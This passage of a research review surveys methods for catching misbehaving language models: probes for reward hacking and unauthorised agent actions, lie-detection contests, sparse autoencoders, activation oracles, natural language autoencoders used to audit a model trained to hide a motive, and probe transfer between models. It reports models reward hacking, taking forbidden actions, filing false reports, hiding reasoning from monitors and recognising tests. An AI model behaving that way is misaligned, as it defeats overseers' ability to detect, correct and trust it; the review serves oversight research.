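### Cheating and unauthorised actions

Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the grader. It is easier to study than lying because it is common. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reward hacked in 50–96% of their runs on three agent benchmarks.

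Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means over simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described chipmakers designing chips to look fast only in speed tests, and another described an image program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general. But both passages describe cheating, so a probe using this direction might also respond to an agent that discusses cheating and decides against it.

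Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss. The flags are useful partly because the models cheat often, so most flags can be correct even at a false-positive rate that would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if cheating were rare. The evidence therefore supports using such probes during training, where cheating is frequent, more than using them to find rare misbehaviour.

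The most carefully controlled of these studies is *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026). It uses 24 kinds of agent task, such as exporting data or granting access, with two versions of each. The versions differ in one fact, such as a line of policy, that determines whether a critical action is allowed. Four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters worked through the tasks with simulated tools. The environment recorded their actions, so violations could be identified directly.

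The probe reads the residual stream at five depths. Its harmless training examples include cases where the agent takes the same critical action but is allowed to, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising an action such as a data export. Fayyazi and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each model and kind of task, so recognising a risky task doesn't raise the score.

The study compared the probe with a text classifier trained on everything the agent had read and written, and with a language model that had no special training and read the agent's reasoning. All three had the same information up to the same moment.

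| Moment and comparison | Probe | Text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Before the action, against the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the action, against the same action when allowed | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before a false report, ordinary prompt | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| Before a false report, agent told to hide its reasoning about permissions | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

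The probe also helped prevent violations. When it flagged an action, the system added a steering vector to the agent's activations and had the agent rewrite its turn. If the probe flagged the new turn too, the system asked an approver before the action ran. The test runs started from points where an earlier run had broken the rules, so violations were far more common than in ordinary runs. The share of runs with violations fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma 4 and from 41% to 7% for Qwen 3.8, but only from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. The agents completed about as much permitted work as before. Steering only once was much less effective. For Gemma 4, 70% of the violations it initially prevented happened later in the run.

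The probe seems to detect the agent's belief that an action isn't allowed. It did not fire on an outside benchmark in which attackers plant instructions signed in the user's name, because the agents took the instructions as genuine. After refitting on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, the probe distinguished obeying a planted instruction from ordinary work with an AUROC of 0.92–0.98. A monitor like this would miss a violation by an agent that wrongly thinks it has permission.

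### Would a good reader of the transcript do as well?

In Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment, once an agent had written out its plan, both text monitors were better than the probe at telling a forbidden action from the same action when allowed. A gate based on the reasoning monitor prevented about as many violations as one based on the probe, at the same false-positive rate. Before the plan existed, the probe had a real but tiny lead, and its AUROC was not far above chance.

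The best evidence that probes have an advantage comes from agents told to keep permissions out of their reasoning. With these agents, the probe beat the reasoning monitor by 0.157, but it beat the trained text classifier by only 0.031, which could easily be chance. Combining several internal probes increased the lead over the classifier to 0.093, on a sample with only 32 false reports.

The difference in time and compute is much clearer. The reasoning monitor took 33 seconds per action and used 4 to 64 times as much compute as the agent's own turn, while the probe took under a tenth of a second and used almost no compute.

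Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026, had similar results for lying. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for models of 27 to 120 billion parameters, with or without access to activations. EleutherAI's text-only method, built around a small judge model, had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised it to 0.945. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day scored about 0.95 without internal signals and 0.97 with them. The organisers' own linear probes averaged 0.57 to 0.64, below the 0.76 of a simple text judge. EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a wider range of deception data, and each ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

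The comparison probably favoured judging from text, because most of the lies contradicted common knowledge and the judge could check the facts. In one experiment, judges could also detect some lies about what a model knew. Gemma 3 claimed not to know the answers to 120 trivia questions, half of which it could answer. Its replies were identical, but three judges distinguished the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.66–0.76, apparently by estimating how likely a model was to know each answer. That approach wouldn't work for a lie about an agent's own plans.

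A probe can also succeed by using evidence in the transcript. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979 without access to Gemini's internal states, so the evidence must have been in the text. However, the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsified runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, and 56.8% when it allowed 2%.

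Activations look most valuable when a model writes no reasoning. Cooney and colleagues ordered models to lie, and on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers directly, GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.53 as a judge, while Apollo's probe scored 0.84. A wrong answer to a trivia question could be a lie or a mistake, and without any reasoning the judge has little evidence to tell which. But Cooney and colleagues didn't show the judge the system prompt, which contained the order to lie, whereas Llama had read it before producing the activations. The probe may therefore have been detecting the order rather than the lie.

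### Better probes, larger models or easier tests

Part of the recent improvement comes from better training data. The newer probes are still linear, but their harmless training examples, such as Fayyazi and colleagues' permitted actions and von Klinski and colleagues' orders to answer wrongly, rule out the obvious shortcuts. Training data also mattered in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), where probes that were nearly perfect on clean data collapsed when the writing style changed. After training on varied styles, they averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles they had never seen. Kumar also found that one direction captured only part of the signal, and that probes using five or more directions did consistently better.

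Detectors also work better on more capable models, at least when the models are told to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and each detector's performance correlated with model capability (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). Size alone can't explain the newer results, though, because Fayyazi and colleagues' models have fewer than half as many parameters as the Llama model that Apollo used.

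Easier tests probably account for much of the rest. Cheating and unauthorised actions leave records, and agents usually write about them beforehand, which is why text monitors also score above 0.9 on them. The trained secrets were harder to detect, and the best probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on them. The newer studies don't cover that case, because von Klinski and colleagues' characters state their falsehoods openly, and Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe.

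## Do methods that need no labels generalise better?

A probe can detect only properties that its labelled training examples illustrate, and it often learns the wrong one, such as the phrasing of one dataset or the presence of an order to lie. Some researchers therefore build tools from ordinary text without labels, and use them to describe whatever an activation contains. These tools can't pick up flaws from a labelled dataset, and they might reveal something that nobody thought to look for. So far they have been worse than probes at detecting a known property in unfamiliar text. They have been more useful for finding unexpected things, but someone still has to check whether each finding is true.

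### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models with between about 16,000 and a million features each. Given an activation $h$, the SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each number in $f$ measures how active one feature is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

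$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

over activations from a large amount of general text. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises the use of many features: in early SAEs, $S$ was the sum of the numbers in $f$, and in many later ones it is a count of the active features. A third design, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.

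Suppose one feature stands for French text, with direction (1, 0, 0), and another for cooking, with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 3, 4) is then exactly 2 × French + 5 × cooking. Dropping the French feature would add 2² = 4 to the error and reduce the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 5, the SAE's loss is lower without the French feature.

These methods are attractive because nobody has to choose concepts such as French or cooking in advance. But the training objective rewards a feature for how much of the activation it explains, averaged over general text. A concept that is rare or weakly represented may therefore not be among the learned features, even if it matters a lot for safety.

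### Tests against plain probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a handful of them should help with unfamiliar inputs, because it would have little capacity to learn accidental patterns. Two groups tested this idea in 2025.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no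 meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

For eight of the tasks, the researchers also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probes. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most to English and not at all to French, so the description was accurate for the text it was based on but not in general.

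They also tried removing features that a language model ranked as irrelevant. This raised AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem was therefore that the features themselves didn't generalise, rather than accidental correlations.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while its plain probes combined tokens in a way that works poorly. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this SAE method on 60 datasets, it beat plain last-token probes on 19.6% of them. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added attention probes to the comparison, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

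Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a test closer to real monitoring. They trained detectors of harmful intent on requests that included four jailbreaks, and tested them on new datasets with two jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. They added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The results were roughly the reverse of what they had expected:

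- A plain linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.
- No single SAE feature could fit even the training data.
- About 20 features together fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The rebuilt activations had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed the larger drop.

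The features may have failed because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the concept may be simple and the SAE may have learned it badly. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, and they are no longer sure that a perfect SAE should beat a probe on unfamiliar data. They cut back their basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

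SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this difference before training any probes, so the probe's near-perfect score is partly due to an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They could also find it without an SAE, by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at what it responded to.

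These tests all used labelled data, the setting where SAEs are least useful. They are good evidence against replacing probes with SAEs, but weaker evidence about using SAEs to look for something unknown.

### Different features from the same model

If SAE features were a model's real concepts, training an SAE twice on the same model should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than an older design. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

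Later work makes this less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another run. The features that reappear contribute most of what is needed to rebuild the activation and preserve the model's predictions. Each of the others contributes little on its own, and they mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

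Even the unstable features reflect real structure. Suppose a concept occupies a plane in activation space, as the circle of weekdays does. One run might describe the plane with a north–south and an east–west direction, and another with two diagonals. None of the features would match between runs, but both pairs would describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in an artificial model where they knew the right answer.

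For monitoring, this means that strong features are the most likely to survive retraining. If an alarm depends on a rare feature, that feature may have no counterpart in the next SAE, even if the underlying information is still there. A feature's readable description guarantees little, since Heap and colleagues found that SAEs get similar readability scores on untrained and trained networks.

### Language models that answer questions about activations

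An SAE feature comes without a description, so someone has to collect the text that activates it and guess what the examples have in common. The guess can be wrong. One feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Another line of research avoids this step by having a language model take activations as input and reply in words. In 2024, Costarelli and colleagues trained "meta-models", which take activations from one language model and answer questions about it, and Pan and colleagues developed a similar method, LatentQA. To get training activations whose contents they know, researchers give the model an instruction, such as to write a paradox about quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation that follows. The instruction supplies the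 answers to questions about those activations, so the method does use labels, but prompts can generate them in bulk.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training by adding classification tasks and a task that needs no labels, in which the system receives activations and predicts the surrounding text. Each addition improved results on tests far from the training data. In one test, they trained a model to help a user guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. An activation oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game from the model's activations.

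An activation oracle may answer correctly without learning anything about the model's processing. If it can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation, it can answer from that text as any reader would. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model with only the text did as well as two such methods. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem as a reason the systems are hard to evaluate. It also finds flaws in the usual training data, and improves results somewhat with better conversations, activations from several layers and tokens, and text that the model wrote itself.

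Questions also give an oracle something to guess from. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, a yes could come from the activation or from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 to compare with their own method, found that simply rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 points. In one case, an oracle asked to explain Claude's answer about bypassing electronic locks made up a rationale, saying that the user had chosen the phrase "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable.

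### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, does not take a question as input. Like an SAE, it learns by compressing an activation and rebuilding it, but the compressed form is text of up to about 500 tokens.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt, and writes an explanation. The activation reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces a vector. It needs just the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $AR(z)$ the rebuilt vector, the training loss is

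$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

which is the average squared error over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for each. Anthropic reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy.

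Training directly on this loss fails because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to represent to continue each one. The verbalizer learns to produce that description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

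The two parts then train together, repeating four steps:

1. Draw a batch of activations from general text.
2. Have the verbalizer write explanations for them.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild each activation, and adjust it to reduce the error.
4. Reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to a small error.

The fourth step uses reinforcement learning because an ordinary training signal can't pass backwards through the choice of words in an explanation. Instead, the verbalizer tries several explanations and shifts towards the ones that score well. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far. At the end, FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

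The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two parts could in principle learn a private code, and in early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE rose. The researchers therefore checked the finished systems by rewording explanations, reordering their points, and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

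An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The missing part could be unimportant, or it could contain something that is hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might be unable to verbalize a hidden trigger that a linear method could detect.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one example, references to Russian appeared in the explanations long before the reply began, and before the only apparent clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same early signs in all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language.

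This suggested that the model had learned to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The team searched the training data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with replies in the original language. This is strong evidence for the method, because the explanations led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without an NLA. The pattern would have been hard to find with a probe, since nobody would have thought to collect the examples needed to train one.

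In a second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead. That conclusion depends on how one reads the explanations.

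The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number while its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. In a rhyming couplet, a similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" redirected the rhyme about half the time.

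These interventions show that some of what the text describes affects behaviour, but they are fragile. Small changes to the wording of the number experiment altered its result, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original result through Anthropic's public service.

### False details

NLA explanations often contain errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentions. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each explanation's claims about the text and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

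Two signs help separate true claims from false ones. True claims recur more often in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harms the reconstruction more, although the effect of deletion is too noisy to settle individual cases. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims, and the quality of the writing declined.

All of these checks concern the input text, which a reader can consult. A claim that the model suspects a trap, or plans to mislead a grader, can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe or an SAE is much less able to do. The known error rate is therefore a reason to treat claims about a model's thinking with caution, but it doesn't measure how often those claims are wrong.

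### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic's auditing benchmark tests whether tools can find something without being told what to look for. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to be misaligned. Training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The preferences included recipes with chocolate and answers that don't tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

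An investigating agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause. It had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just notice the odd recipes.

Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with an SAE that was not trained on them. A real auditor might not know which documents matter, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text only. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data. Typically, an agent prompted the model until it did something odd, then found an explanation that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases. Agents with the SAE found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The SAE did not reliably improve their success rate.

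This is the best evidence that a method without labels can go beyond its training text, but several things limit it:

- The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have carried knowledge of the fictional study in its own weights.
- An NLA at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models at all. The researchers chose an earlier layer because previous work had located the concept there.
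- When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA gave no benefit. It did raise the success rate of agents that could search all the training data.
- The NLA helped agents explain the odd habits, but didn't help them find significantly more of them.

The result also comes from one model with one planted motive. An auditor facing a new model wouldn't know which layer to read, and would probably have to train several NLAs.

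### Reading individual neurons

Researchers use SAEs and NLAs on the assumption that a model's neurons are too muddled to interpret directly. Neurons are the numbers that an MLP computes between reading from the residual stream and writing back to it. The MLP transforms each neuron separately, so neurons, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, are not an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers mostly gave up on interpreting them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

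On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

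His explanation is that a neuron develops by adding related cases to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata also re-examined the most famous muddled neuron, which is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. As this would predict, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern design but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

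A sceptic can reply that someone who looks hard enough will usually find a theme. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before a case counts and how broadly its job may be defined, and he treats the 90% as a rough indication. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

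The size of the improvement is also unclear. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, which is a fairer comparison. Because the model is the same, the rise must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

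Separate work gives the general idea some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could trace a computation through about as few neurons as SAE features. If that holds widely, researchers could skip the SAE, which discards information and varies between training runs.

Interpretable neurons would not be enough to monitor a model. Nanda objects that neurons act together, so one for pointed objects and one for socks could both be part of a dangerous plan. Cammarata expects that understanding each neuron will make the others easier to interpret, and that "deception" is made of many smaller parts. Finding the combination that matters might still require examples of deception. His percentages also don't measure whether a neuron's description holds in new settings, and the description of the "living room" feature did not.

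Anthropic's July 2026 work on "J-space" concerns where in a model to look and has little to do with labels. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a small internal workspace in which Claude holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words, alongside a far larger volume of automatic computation. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place this workspace in a band of intermediate layers. A monitor might benefit from concentrating on it, but would miss anything that the automatic computation handled alone.

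### What has to be rebuilt, and what has to be interpreted

All of these methods depend on the model in question, and they leave different amounts of work for whoever reads the output:

| Method | What must be redone for a new model | What someone must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probe; the labelled examples are reusable | A score, whose meaning depends on the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | The autoencoder, for each layer, and the description of every feature | Texts that activate each feature |
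| Activation oracle | The oracle, trained on the new model's activations | Answers that can change with the wording of the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | The verbalizer and the reconstructor, for each layer | Passages that mix true and false claims |
| Individual neurons | No training, but a description of every neuron | Texts that activate each neuron |

An NLA takes the most work to rebuild. The general text and the warm-start summaries are reusable, but both parts of the NLA start from the model's own weights. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. NLAs seem to transfer between closely related versions of a model, although Anthropic hasn't studied this carefully.

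Methods that need no labels also tend to need them again when researchers want to measure something. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, produced an explanation for each token, and had a language model decide whether any of the explanations referred to being tested. To check this grader, two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. The hardest part was telling explanations that mention a test from those that only describe the format of a question, a distinction that Devbunova's probe had also missed. The 97% agreement shows that the grader reads explanations as people do, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right about the model.

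To test that, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the model's suspicion. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use, and it rose and fell when they steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. On 11 tests that they rewrote to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were within noise. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses showed awareness, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real.

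The NLA measure would make a poor alarm because it flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing tests, and a 4% false-positive rate would overwhelm reviewers. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness than the model's written reasoning showed, because the 50 randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Reading more tokens takes a lot of compute, since each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and the method becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

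Dropping labels therefore moves most of the generalisation problem into interpretation. Where a probe can fail because its examples were too narrow, a feature or neuron can fail because someone named it from too narrow a set of texts, and an NLA can describe a motive that isn't there. Errors of interpretation are easier to notice than a probe's errors, because investigators can check a written claim against the text or by experiment, as with the Russian replies. Methods that need no labels are therefore much better suited to audits, where investigators have time to follow up a few leads, than to monitoring live traffic.

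The two kinds of tool could also work together. An NLA could suggest what to look for, and researchers could then collect examples and train a probe that runs on everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose training the reconstructor to turn a written description directly into a probe. Researchers would then not need to collect training examples, though they would still need to test the probe on unfamiliar ones.

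## Can a monitor be kept when the model is updated or replaced?

AI companies replace their models every few months, and a probe built for one model gives meaningless scores on the next. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to transfer the old probe to the new model instead of training another. Their methods work well for some properties, such as which answer to a trivia question is correct, but fail for others, sometimes even when a probe trained on the new model works well. Smaller updates to the same model are less disruptive, but some also break probes.

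### Why an old probe fails on a new model

The deception probe in the three-number example has the direction (2, 0, −1) and a threshold of 2.5. It flags an answer with activation (2.5, 1, 1), which scores 4. Suppose a second model stores the same content with the first and third coordinates swapped, so the same answer has activation (1, 1, 2.5). The old probe scores it 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 − 1 × 2.5 = −0.5 and misses it.

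The swap doesn't change the angles between activations. In the first model, the answer's activation is about 46 degrees from the honest average, (1, 0, 2), and about 21 degrees from the deceptive average, (3, 0, 1). In the second model, the averages are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3), and the angles are still about 46 and 21 degrees. A monitor that flags any answer whose activation is closer in angle to the deceptive average than to the honest one would work on both models.

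Real models don't differ in such a tidy way, but the same is true if the second model rotates the whole space, because rotation preserves angles. Stretching can change them. If the second coordinate of the answer's activation were five times as large, the angles would be about 69 and 62 degrees, making the answer much harder to classify by angle. A newly trained probe could ignore that coordinate.

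### Anchors

An anchor is one of a fixed set of example inputs that researchers run through every model. In 2023, Moschella and colleagues proposed describing an activation by its similarity to a set of anchors, and used these "relative representations" to connect parts of separately trained networks. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, applied the idea to probes. For an input $x$, a layer $\ell$ and anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, they compute

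$$r_\ell(x) = \big[s(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a_1)), \dots, s(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a_k))\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The function $s$ measures the angle between two vectors. The result has one number per anchor, whatever the size of the model's activations. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression on those numbers.

This version still needs a layer in the new model that corresponds to the one in the old model. The most informative place to read varies between models. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, looked for signs that an answer was wrong, and found that the best layer and token for Mistral 7B scored about 0.07 AUROC below the best choice on both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Bakker and Louizos avoid the choice by joining the activations from all $L$ layers into one long vector before measuring the angles:

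$$g(x) = \big(h_0(x), h_1(x), \dots, h_{L-1}(x)\big), \qquad R(x) = \big[s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\big].$$

With Llama 3.1 8B and 300 anchors, $g(x)$ has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers and $R(x)$ has 300. Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers before computing the angle, so layers with larger activations influence it more.

To move a probe to a new model, researchers train it on the old model's angles and freeze it. They then run the anchors through the new model once and apply the frozen probe to the new model's angles. This requires no labelled examples for the new model.

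### How well the probes carried over

Bakker and Louizos used six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B. They tested three kinds of monitoring:

- Trivia. The model answers multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, SciQ, which covers science, and a general-knowledge part of the MMLU benchmark. The probe reads the last token of the prompt and predicts either the option the model will pick or the correct option.
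- Safety. The model replies to prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labels each reply, and the probe predicts that label from the reply's activations.
- Mathematics. The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution to a problem from the MATH benchmark and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Some of the six models solved too few problems, so this test used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

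The table gives AUROC with each model treated in turn as the new one. The trivia probes predict which of two options is correct. The fourth column averages the probes from all the other models. The last column uses the probe that did best on the remaining models, chosen without labels from the new one.

| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probes from other models | Best-looking probe from another model |
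|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Within one model, reducing an activation to a few hundred angles hardly lowered the monitor's performance, and improved it on MATH. When the monitor was moved between models, the drop ranged from 0.002 on SciQ to 0.166 on TruthfulQA. Predictions of which option a model was about to pick transferred best, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every set of questions.

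Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B happen to have the same number of layers and equally long activations, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other. Without anchors, these probes averaged 0.48 on the trivia tests, no better than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 0.94 on the same pair of models.

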